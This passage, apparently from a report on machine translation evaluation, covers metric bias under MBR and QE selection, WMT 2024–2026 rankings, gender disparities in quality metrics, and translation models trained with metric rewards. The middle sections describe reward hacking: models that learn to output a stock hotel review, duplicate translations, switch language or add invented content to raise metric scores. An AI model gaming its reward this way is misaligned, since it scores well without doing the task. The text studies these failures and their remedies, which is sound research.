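The usual defence is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. This works only if the two metrics have no errors in common, such as giving high scores to the same bad translations.

In the illustrative arithmetic for metric bias, the best-scoring of 128 candidates was 1.8 better than average, and the metric overestimated it by another 1.8. A second metric with unrelated errors would show, on average, only the real gain of 1.8. If the two metrics' errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second metric overestimates the candidate by half as much, 0.9 on average, and shows a gain of 2.7, a third of which isn't real.

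Most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data, so Pombal and colleagues expect them to share errors. On the English–Chinese test set, COMET and BLEURT scores for translations of the same source had a correlation of 0.75. This alone is weak evidence of shared errors, because two accurate metrics would also correlate, and COMET's correlation with chrF was 0.67. The better evidence is that when BLEURT selected the translations, COMET scores were again too high relative to chrF, though by less than when COMET selected them.

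The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues gives the most direct evidence against the defence. Averaged over 14 language pairs, MBR with MetricX, a Google metric, raised scores on two metrics from the translation company Unbabel, XCOMET-XXL (from 82.3 to 85.5) and CometKiwi23-XXL (from 76.8 to 79.0). Scores fell slightly on COMET-22, also from Unbabel (from 85.2 to 84.9), and fell on BLEURT (from 77.3 to 76.6). Human raters, who covered six of the pairs, found no general improvement over greedy decoding. Some outside metrics therefore did not overestimate quality, but without human ratings an evaluator would not have known which ones were right.

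Using several outside metrics doesn't solve the problem if all of them miss the same error. Tan and colleagues kept their selection metric, CometKiwi-22, out of the evaluation, but the four neural metrics they used instead also missed the language switching in Icelandic, which affected only the overlap metrics' scores.

Trusting the overlap metrics over the neural ones would have been a mistake in one case from the same study. According to BLEU and chrF++, a small model with 1,024 candidates never beat a larger model with one, but the Japanese raters rated the 3-billion-parameter model with selection above single samples from the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Disagreement between overlap and neural metrics doesn't show which are right, but it is a good reason to ask human raters.

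### Predicting the score without interference

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which replaces the compromised score with a prediction from other metrics. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations that no metric selected, such as a model's greedy output, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model to predict each COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
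3. Score the translations selected with COMET on the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score instead of the actual one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that greedy translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores usually have a COMET score of about 87. If a translation selected with COMET has the same combination but a COMET score of 90, MintAdjust lowers that score to about 87. The method needs no human ratings, but it does not remove any overestimate that the other metrics share with COMET.

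The test case was Unbabel's entry to WMT 2024, based on Tower-v2 and MBR with COMET. One baseline was AutoRank, the WMT organisers' method for combining metrics. The 2024 version rescales each metric's average scores to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst of N systems, then averages the rescaled values. Pombal and colleagues chose their own metrics for it, so they tested the organisers' method but not the ranking the organisers published.

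Soft pairwise accuracy measures how closely each method agrees with the human ratings. For each pair of systems, it takes two p-values for one system being better than the other, one from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores, and subtracts the difference between them from 1. To score well, a metric must therefore rank the two systems in the same order as people do, with about the same confidence. The table gives averages over 11 language pairs, both for all pairs of systems that include the Tower entry and for only the pairs that compare Tower with three strong LLMs.

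| Method | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust did better than AutoRank, but its advantage over COMET, the metric it was meant to correct, was only 0.0001 for all systems and 0.007 for the strong ones. It was more accurate than COMET in seven of the 11 language pairs, but a drop from 0.81 to 0.72 in English–Ukrainian cancelled most of those gains. Uncorrected COMET also did better than MetricX and XCOMET, so switching to either would have made this evaluation slightly worse.

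A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866, compared with 0.834 for AutoRank with the same metrics. This margin is more useful, but Pombal and colleagues found the version by comparing many combinations on the same test set. It would have to do as well on another year's systems before anyone could rely on it.

### The WMT rankings of 2024 and 2025

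The annual WMT translation task tests interference under real conditions. The organisers rank the systems automatically, and professional annotators then rate many of the same translations. In both years, the annotators mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in a passage and then scoring it from 0 to 100.

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that the Tower entry came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs but was among the winners of the human evaluation in eight. No other participating team did as well, though the general LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine. Tower was a very good system, as the automatic ranking suggested, but it was not the best for every pair. The organisers think this mismatch probably arose because the ranking used the same metric as Tower's MBR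 decoding. The ranking, AutoRank, actually used MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL, and the second is only a relative of the COMET model that selected Tower's translations. The organisers had chosen two metrics with different underlying language models to reduce bias, but this was not enough.

For 2025, the WMT organisers extended AutoRank to five metrics: two LLM judges, two reference-based metrics and one QE metric. They also changed the scaling so that a few very bad systems would no longer compress the differences between the other systems' scores. Before the human results were ready, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR.

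*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives final results for the general LLM Command A and for CommandA-WMT, which was built on it and used preference tuning and MBR decoding. Annotators rated both versions in eight language pairs. The best AutoRank value is 1. For the human scores, higher is better, and the Korean ones are MQM penalties.

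| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
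| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs. Based on the organisers' rank ranges, calculated from significance tests, the human results were clearly better in three pairs (English–Czech and the two into Ukrainian), clearly worse in two (Czech–German and English–Egyptian Arabic), and not clearly different in the rest. The tuning and the MBR decoding changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the gap between AutoRank and the human scores. The large drop in Egyptian Arabic probably has a simpler explanation, since the organisers report that systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that QE metrics are likely to miss.

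AutoRank overrated some systems that used metric-guided decoding but not others, so the use of MBR alone is not enough to predict whether a system will be overrated. Algharb and Wenyiil both combined MBR with QE on a model of 14 billion parameters. Algharb was the sole winner of the human evaluation from English into Chinese, although three systems had AutoRank values better than its 4.2. From English into Ukrainian, Algharb and Wenyiil shared first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general LLM. From English into Japanese, In2x, which also used MBR, had a much better AutoRank value than Mistral-Medium (2.3 against 5.5), but people ranked In2x between 9th and 16th and Mistral-Medium between 2nd and 5th.

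The 2025 automatic ranking, AutoRank, failed most clearly on Shy-hunyuan-MT, and indirect interference seems to have been involved. AutoRank placed the system first in 15 of 16 language pairs, but its human rank range included first place only for Italian and Korean. Its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from an LLM judge prompted with GEMBA. AutoRank included a smaller XCOMET model and two GEMBA judges, and the organisers name the training rewards as a possible cause of the failure. They had added the judges partly to reduce the bias towards reranking systems, but some participants had already used the same method as a reward.

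The human rankings also have weaknesses. The correlation between annotators who rated the same texts was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese, so small differences in those rankings are uncertain. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. For Serbian, a researcher who checked some of the ratings found that annotators had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong.

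### What changed in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate, so interference could get an overrated system into the human evaluation and keep a better competitor out. In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate all systems, without automatic metrics first reducing their number. To keep the work manageable, WMT planned to sample the weaker systems less and less as ratings came in, though it could still remove obviously bad outliers. The findings paper on the 2026 task is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, according to the citation in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models.

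The new procedure removes AutoRank's influence on which systems are rated, but the references could still introduce interference. According to WMT, the references for the 2026 task on automatic evaluation are machine translations post-edited by people, or pseudo-references selected and reviewed automatically by a system. If a metric selected a pseudo-reference, an evaluation that uses it could favour translations with the qualities that metric overrates, even if the evaluation uses a different metric.

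LLM judges are also taking over both the selection and the evaluation of translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had LLMs compare candidate translations in pairs and vote for the best. They report that this clearly outperformed scoring each candidate separately in offline tests on the WMT25 data. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge without reference translations, on the grounds that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. The WMT25 results support this choice for ranking whole systems but not for scoring individual segments. Developers who select with one LLM judge and evaluate with another will need to know whether the two share errors, just as with COMET and BLEURT.

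### What a wrong ranking costs

Anyone who chooses a translation system from automatic scores risks paying for the one that best suits the metric. In the 2025 results, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in 13 of the language pairs with ESA scores. In eight of them, its human score was less than four points below the best machine system's, a gap that many buyers would accept. But the gap was 8.5 points for Estonian, 14.4 for Icelandic and 73.8 for Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 77.0.

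A buyer who needs Egyptian Arabic could find a failure that large by showing a few pages to a native speaker. The gap in Icelandic would be harder to notice, because both systems make mistakes and the buyer would need many rated passages to tell them apart. A hospital or public office that buys one system for many languages is unlikely to test each language this way. It can at least ask the supplier which metrics were used to select the output or the training data, and disregard claims based on those or related metrics.

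In 2025, WMT evaluated 15 language pairs only automatically, including English into Bengali, Hindi, Persian and Vietnamese, so these pairs have no human ranking from WMT that year. In the pairs that people did rate, the systems not selected for human evaluation, about 15 to 25 in most pairs, kept their AutoRank position as their official result.

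## How a metric's preferences enter later models

A developer can also use a metric to train a translation model. The metric's preferences then affect everything the model translates, including texts that no metric ever scores. They could spread further if other developers train on those translations, or if people rate them and the ratings train a new metric. This feedback loop has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

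1. **A metric selects translations.** This is common practice among the top WMT systems.
2. **A developer trains a model on the selected translations.** Experiments since 2023 have demonstrated this link and its effect on the model's ordinary output.
3. **People publish or rate the model's translations.** WMT annotators rated systems of this kind in 2025. Publication on the open web is very plausible, but its extent is unknown.
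4. **Those texts or ratings train the next model or metric.** Researchers have trained one model on another's metric-selected translations. That a metric's faults grow over several such generations is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

The practical reason to train with a metric is to save computation. A service that selects at decoding time has to generate a pool of candidates for every text. A developer who trains on selected translations generates candidates only once, to build the training data, and the finished model then translates in a single pass.

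### Training on selected translations

The simplest route treats selected translations as if a person had written them. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, did this in three steps:

1. A teacher model generates 256 candidates for each source sentence, and MBR with BLEURT or reranking with a QE version of MetricX selects one.
2. A student model trains on the source sentences and the selected translations.
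3. The student translates new texts with ordinary beam search.

The teacher can be a larger model or the student itself. In one experiment, a 375-million-parameter model was trained on its own English–German translations of about 30,000 sentences. The table gives its scores on an older version of COMET.

| Further training on | COMET |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.79 |
| Its own beam search output | 57.08 |
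| Its own translations, selected by MBR | 58.02 |
| Its own translations, selected by QE | 59.63 |
| Human translations | 60.95 |

Training on beam search output made the model slightly worse, so the improvement came from the selection. Only the gains from QE selection and from human translations were statistically significant.

A stronger teacher helped more. Finkelstein and colleagues took a student already trained on human translations and trained it further on translations from Google's LLM PaLM 2. Training on PaLM 2's greedy translations raised the student's COMET score by 0.66, compared with 1.40 for QE-selected translations and 2.67 for MBR-selected ones. But BLEURT, the metric used for MBR selection, was trained on the same human ratings as COMET, so part of MBR's lead may come from errors the two metrics share. The human evaluation did not include a student trained on MBR output.

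For the QE route, there are MQM ratings from professional translators:

| English–German system | MQM error score |
|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 1.422 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 1.289 |
| Student trained on human translations | 1.183 |
| The same student, then trained on its own QE-selected translations | 1.099 |
| The same student, then trained on PaLM 2's QE-selected translations | 1.085 |

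Most of the advantage of training on selected translations over selecting at decoding time (1.099 against 1.289) comes from the human translations. The metric-selected translations account for the improvement from 1.183 to 1.099, which Finkelstein and colleagues do not mark as significant. Still, the result shows that a student can learn from QE selection without harm that raters notice, at least with a model of this size and a single round of training.

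A metric can also shape a model by labelling its training data, without selecting anything. Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, scored every sentence pair in their training data with MetricX-QE, sorted the pairs by score into ten groups of equal size and attached the group's number to the source sentence. The model learned what translations in each group look like. To translate a new text, the system attaches the number of the best group to prompt the model for output that MetricX-QE would score highly.

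In a second version, the model itself predicts the group number after finishing a translation. It learned to approximate the metric's scoring, but less accurately, as its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of English–German segments, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE.

A service can replace its decoding-time utility metric in a day, but removing a preference from a trained model takes more training. Selection at decoding time can pick a translation that the metric overrates for some accidental reason, whereas a student model learns what thousands of selected translations have in common. Accidental errors therefore mostly average out in training, but the student can still learn a consistent preference, such as indifference to digits. This is an inference from how training works, and the scores above cannot confirm it.

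### Training on comparisons and rewards

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of translations instead of single ones. A metric scores both, and training makes the better-scoring one more probable relative to the other. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, the quantity to minimise for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred translation, y⁻ the other one, P the model in training, P₀ the model before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The metric's scores do not appear in the formula, only the order they produce. In the meeting example, the QE metric gave the translation with the wrong hour 0.85 and a correct one 0.84. That pair would push the model towards 5 p.m. just as hard as a pair with a gap of 0.50. A developer can reduce this risk by discarding pairs with nearly equal scores.

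In reinforcement learning, the model translates a text, a metric scores the translation, and training uses that score as a reward to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The updated model then produces new translations for the next step. With a QE metric as the reward, training needs only source texts, which makes the method attractive for languages with few human translations.

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates a group of translations for one source, and each translation's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight translations correctly give a time as 3 p.m. and score 0.84, while the other four wrongly give it as 5 p.m. and score 0.85. The mean is 0.845 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the correct translations get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. A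 gap of 0.10 between the scores would give the same advantages. A difference too small to be meaningful can therefore influence training if nothing else separates the scores. A penalty for drifting from the original model usually limits the change.

Reinforcement learning also searches much further than selection does. A decoder can choose only from what an unchanged model produces, so a translation with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be among the candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities. If the metric overrates some strange kind of output, each training step can make that output more common until the model produces little else, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

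### One hotel review for a third of the test set

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this kind of training to expose faults in metrics. Their method, minimum risk training, takes several candidates for each sentence (12 in this case) and adjusts the model to lower the expected loss:

Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Here ŷ is a candidate translation, y the human reference, and Δ the metric-based loss. Models that already translated well were trained further with one metric at a time, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish.

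Training an English-to-German model with BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became strongly negative. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and calls the staff obliging and helpful. Of the 3,003 test sentences, more than a third received this review, 689 with identical text and another 386 with a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 when the reference was "123" and at 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

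In the 2021 MBR experiment by Freitag and colleagues, also from English into German, professional raters preferred translations selected with BLEURT. The two results are compatible because a translation model would almost never produce a hotel review for a news sentence, so MBR could not select one, whereas training made the review probable.

BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, failed in a similar way. The German-to-English model trained with it often produced "Mallorca!" over and over. COMET and UniTE, another learned metric, did not cause this collapse, although training with them lowered BLEU in every translation direction. Training with BLEURT was also stable for translation into English.

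The hotel review probably came from the training data, which contain many similar reviews. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data came from the same source. If so, the metric and the translation model shared a weakness before either influenced the other.

Two remedies stopped the collapse. One mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the exact words of the human translation. The other trained with two metrics at once, BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, which made the outputs as varied as the human translations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a fault in one metric only because another metric lacks it.

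### A reward model that fell behind its translator

Similar failures have appeared with LLMs. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve Chinese-to-English subtitle translation at the video company Bilibili. They trained a reward model to use in place of a standard metric, teaching it to prefer translations by GPT-4o to those by Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller LLM they wanted to improve. The reward model distinguished the two LLMs' translations with 99.5% accuracy.

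The small model then learned to add content that the Chinese text did not contain, and the reward kept rising. When GPT-4o judged the small model's translations against its own, the gap first shrank and then grew again. The reward model had learned only from the small model's early output, so it could no longer judge the later output.

RIVAL retrains the reward model in every round on a mix of the translator's latest output and some older output. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.13 for the original model to 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations reached 3.46. CometKiwi, unlike GPT-4o, scored the third round slightly above the second. GPT-4o's ratings call for caution because it was judging how well the model had learned to compete with GPT-4o's own translations, which it rated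 4.00.

To stabilise training, Li and colleagues had the reward model also predict a BLEU score, and they tested this on WMT data. The table shows the Chinese-to-English results, with BLEU first and CometKiwi second.

| Round | Preference reward only | With predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28.32 / 69.91 | 29.52 / 70.16 |
| Second | 27.65 / 71.19 | 32.90 / 72.37 |
| Third | 26.73 / 73.28 | 33.42 / 73.61 |

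The two metrics diverged in every round without the BLEU prediction, but both rose when it was added. This shows that the new reward prevents a fall in BLEU, as intended, but not whether the translations also became more accurate.

### Right meaning, wrong language

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 in its QE mode as the reward for models that cover about 100 languages. In one example, the model should translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. MetricX scored four faulty outputs on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. It gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. The best of the four scores, −2.05, went to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety.

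Models trained with reinforcement learning quickly began to exploit these weaknesses. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference translation as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as one. A larger model, LLaMAX3-8B, learned to translate into the wrong language.

The remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks. A language identifier gives any output in the wrong language the lowest reward, −25. A word aligner then matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, which lowers the reward for omissions and additions:

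reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

The table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX3-8B. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words. The last two columns cover translation out of seven languages. Outputs in the wrong language get the lowest XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
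| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The human references averaged 62.0 tokens. With only the language check, the model still added material. This made it score worse than the original on spBLEU, but it scored better on XCOMET, so an evaluation with XCOMET alone would have missed the problem.

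Human annotators compared LLaMAX3-8B before and after training with the full reward. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, with 34% ties. From English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 10%, with 39% ties. This is the best evidence that a repaired reward can produce real improvement, although it covers two of 1,414 language pairs and does not show which errors remain.

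Liu and colleagues also used the same reward in a milder way, to select the best of 32 translations, and then fine-tuned the model on the selected ones.

| LLaMAX3-8B, average over all directions | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Fine-tuned on selected translations | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

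Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on all three metrics. Fine-tuning achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU, which measures word overlap, but only 36% of its gain in the neural metrics XCOMET and MetricX, one of which served as the reward. Either better paraphrasing or metric bias could explain why reinforcement learning had a larger relative advantage on the neural metrics.

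### Vague paraphrase and copied source text

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs that write out their reasoning before they translate. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. The models had begun to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. This happened even with COMET, which has access to a human reference.

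The new reward adds BLEU to COMET, and both scores rose together during training. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a combined quality score rose from 61.99 for the original model to 62.47 after fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and 64.77 after reinforcement learning. That score is the average of BLEU and COMET, which make up the reward, and CometKiwi, which is closely related to COMET.

The overlap matters most in comparisons with other systems. On texts from the domains used in training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.62 and GPT-5 scored 66.05. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-5 was not trained on this reward, so the 0.57-point lead is poor evidence that readers would prefer the smaller model. A translation scholar who examined ten of the smaller model's Chinese–English examples praised its handling of complex sentences but found inconsistent terminology and weak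 control of tone.

### Whether the fixes remove the fault

The repairs remove the faults they target. The model trained with BLEURT stopped writing hotel reviews, and LLaMAX3-8B mostly kept to the right language. But in several cases, a repair created a new weakness or made something else worse.

In WALAR, the clearest example, word alignment gives a high score to words copied from the source, since a word matches itself perfectly. It can therefore encourage translations that mix two languages. The language identifier did not reliably detect these, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks the foreign words. Raising the alignment score's weight from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on the validation set but lowered XCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53, and at 25 every metric got worse. They chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more for languages with little data.

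In RIVAL, scores fell in languages outside the training. The CometKiwi score for English-to-German translation dropped from 71.53 for the original model to 68.74 after three rounds with the BLEU prediction, while scores between Chinese and English rose. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the German score further, to 67.88, so the reward is not the only cause. A developer who tests only the trained languages would miss the decline.

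The most common remedy is to add BLEU, but this brings back BLEU's bias against good paraphrases. It also requires human translations, or a model that predicts the BLEU score.

The repairs mostly target failures that are easy to detect automatically, such as a wrong language, repeated text or a suspicious length. Small factual errors are harder to detect. A language check accepts both "3 p.m." and "5 p.m.", and a word aligner will match the two if it represents the numbers similarly. BLEU does penalise the wrong digit, but only as much as it would penalise a harmless synonym in the same place. A repaired reward could therefore prevent every visible collapse and still train a model with the same blind spots that metrics have at decoding time.

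### Which models of 2025 and 2026 used metric rewards

Metric rewards are now also used outside experiments on metrics. The table lists translation models whose use of these rewards is publicly documented. The information on R1-T1 and MT-R1-Zero comes from Ye and colleagues' summary of earlier work.

| Model | Year | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2025 | XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge prompted with GEMBA |
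| R1-T1 | 2025 | COMET |
| MT-R1-Zero | 2025 | Rule-based and neural metrics |
| RIVAL | 2025 | Learned reward model, in one version with predicted BLEU |
| WALAR versions of LLaMAX3, Qwen3 and TranslateGemma | 2026 | MetricX-24, word alignment and a language check |
| Translation with Thought | 2026 | BLEU and COMET |

The list is incomplete, and developers of models not on it may also have used metrics. The WALAR models are available for download, so other developers can build on them or use them to generate training data. WALAR started from three existing models, and any preferences they acquired in earlier training could carry over to the WALAR models.

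### From one generation to the next

RIVAL comes closest to a complete loop. The translator's outputs trained the next reward model, which then trained the next translator. But every training pair labeled the translator's own output as the worse of the two, which worked against any way of gaming the reward that the translator had just learned.

Machine translations on the web are not labelled as such. If a developer collects them as ordinary training data, the next model will learn from them as if they were human translations, including any errors that the metric failed to penalise. Filtering with a related metric would probably not help, since it would tend to keep the same translations. The strength of this effect depends on the share of such text in the training data, which nobody outside the companies can easily measure.

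Human ratings could weaken the loop. A metric trained on the very low WMT ratings of Shy-hunyuan-MT in Egyptian Arabic might learn to penalise this kind of output. But human ratings would do little about errors that annotators also overlook, such as a wrong digit, or about language pairs that WMT scored only automatically.

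## Unequal treatment by gender and language

Some of a metric's faults mainly affect particular groups of people. A group disparity is a systematic difference in how well a metric treats translations about, or for, different groups, such as women and men, or readers of Amharic and readers of Wolof. Unlike metric bias, which results from selection, a group disparity exists in the scores before any selection. A metric can have a group disparity and still agree well with human raters on average, because a small, constant preference hardly lowers the correlation with their ratings. That preference can still decide every choice between candidates that are otherwise equal.

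### The same sentence in two genders

English often leaves out a person's gender where other languages must express it. "I am a friend" becomes *soy amigo* in Spanish if the speaker is a man and *soy amiga* if she is a woman. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested whether QE metrics score such pairs equally. They used English sentences with two professional translations that differed only in the gendered words, so any difference in score comes from those words.

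The study covered 11 metrics and eight target languages: Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Seven were neural models from the CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX families, and four were LLMs, including GPT-4o, prompted to give a score from 0 to 100. For sentences that leave the gender open, Zaranis and colleagues divided the feminine version's score by the masculine version's, so a fair metric has a ratio of 1.

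Most metrics scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. Only the two MetricX models showed no significant difference, and only in German. Within the CometKiwi family, larger models had a stronger masculine bias, so a larger metric does not by itself remove the bias.

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with some newer metrics and found a difference in the same direction in every case. The table gives the feminine-to-masculine ratios.

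| Metric | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| MetricX-24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to mark errors | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

Most gaps are only a few per cent, but different metrics' scores fall in different parts of their scales, so a ratio of 0.98 may be a trivial gap for one metric and a large one for another.

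A translator can also avoid the choice by using gender-neutral wording. Zaranis and colleagues argue that a metric should score this at least as high as a gendered version, because it adds nothing that the source left out. In Spanish, Italian and German, all the metrics except MetricX and the prompted LLM Mistral 7B scored neutral wordings significantly lower than gendered ones. Part of the penalty may be unrelated to gender, since a neutral version often requires rephrasing the sentence and so differs in more than one word.

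### When the text settles the gender

Some sentences make a person's gender clear, such as one that begins "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as" and then names her professions. Only one gendered form is then correct in the translation. Zaranis and colleagues counted how often each metric gave the wrong form an equal or higher score than the correct one, using both human translations and Google Translate output. They kept only pairs of machine translations with the right gender and similar BLEU scores. A ratio above 1 means the metric makes more errors when the person is a woman.

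| Metric | Errors, human translations | Feminine-to-masculine error ratio | Errors, machine translations | Feminine-to-masculine error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 13% | 1.34 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 9% | 1.18 | 11% | 1.60 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 9% | 1.62 |
| XCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 12% | 1.96 |
| XCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 10% | 1.23 |
| MetricX-23 L | 31% | 1.25 | 34% | 1.17 |
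| MetricX-23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 14% | 1.33 |

These ratios are less precise than they look. Each is an average of the ratios for eight languages, so a language with a handful of errors counts as much as one with hundreds. CometKiwi 22 had a ratio of 2.5 in German and 0.68 in Hindi. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, it chose the right form 99.2% of the time in German and 55.3% in Hindi, so the German ratio must come from very few errors. Pooling the errors from all languages would probably bring CometKiwi 22 much closer to parity. The evidence of a masculine preference is stronger for sentences that do not specify gender.

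The disparity is also clear when only the preceding sentence reveals the gender. QE metrics normally score one sentence at a time, so Zaranis and colleagues added the preceding English sentence to both the source and the translation. In a second version, they translated that sentence before adding it to the translation. The table shows error rates for men and women separately.

| Metric | Men, context in English | Women, context in English | Men, context translated | Women, context translated |
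|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 32% | 25% | 10% | 28% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 9% | 19% | 8% | 19% |
| XCOMET XL | 11% | 45% | 9% | 37% |
| MetricX-23 XL | 17% | 26% | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 61% | not tested | not tested |

Translating the context cut CometKiwi 22's errors for men by two thirds and slightly increased its errors for women. The overall error rate fell from 28% to 19%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen an improvement. The metric may simply have scored masculine forms higher more often, which is correct whenever the person is a man.

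GPT-4o gave both forms the same score in 38% of cases, and the study counts these ties as errors. A tie leaves the decoder's choice to chance or to an irrelevant difference in wording, rather than pushing it towards the masculine form.

### From a small gap to a regular choice

Suppose a system translates "The doctor arrived late" into Spanish, and the pool contains *El médico llegó tarde* and *La médica llogó tarde*. If the masculine version scores 0.850 and the feminine-to-masculine score ratio equals CometKiwi 22's average for Spanish, 0.983, the feminine version scores about 0.836. QE reranking picks the masculine version, and would do so even if the gap were 0.0001, because it uses only the order of the scores. Even if the model produces each version half the time, the doctor is male in the translation of every such sentence.

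Candidates usually differ in other ways too, so a feminine version can win if the metric scores its wording higher. Suppose that these differences add a random, normally distributed amount to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is larger than the gender gap of 0.014. With one candidate of each gender, the masculine one wins about 69% of the time. With eight of each, a masculine candidate wins about 80% of the time, and with 64 of each, about 88%. A large pool contains high-scoring wordings for both genders, so differences in wording matter less and the gender gap decides the winner more often. A developer who enlarges the pool to improve quality therefore also makes the output follow the metric's gender preference more consistently.

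The example assumes a balanced pool. If the model itself almost always writes *el médico*, the metric has little left to change.

### What reached the delivered translations

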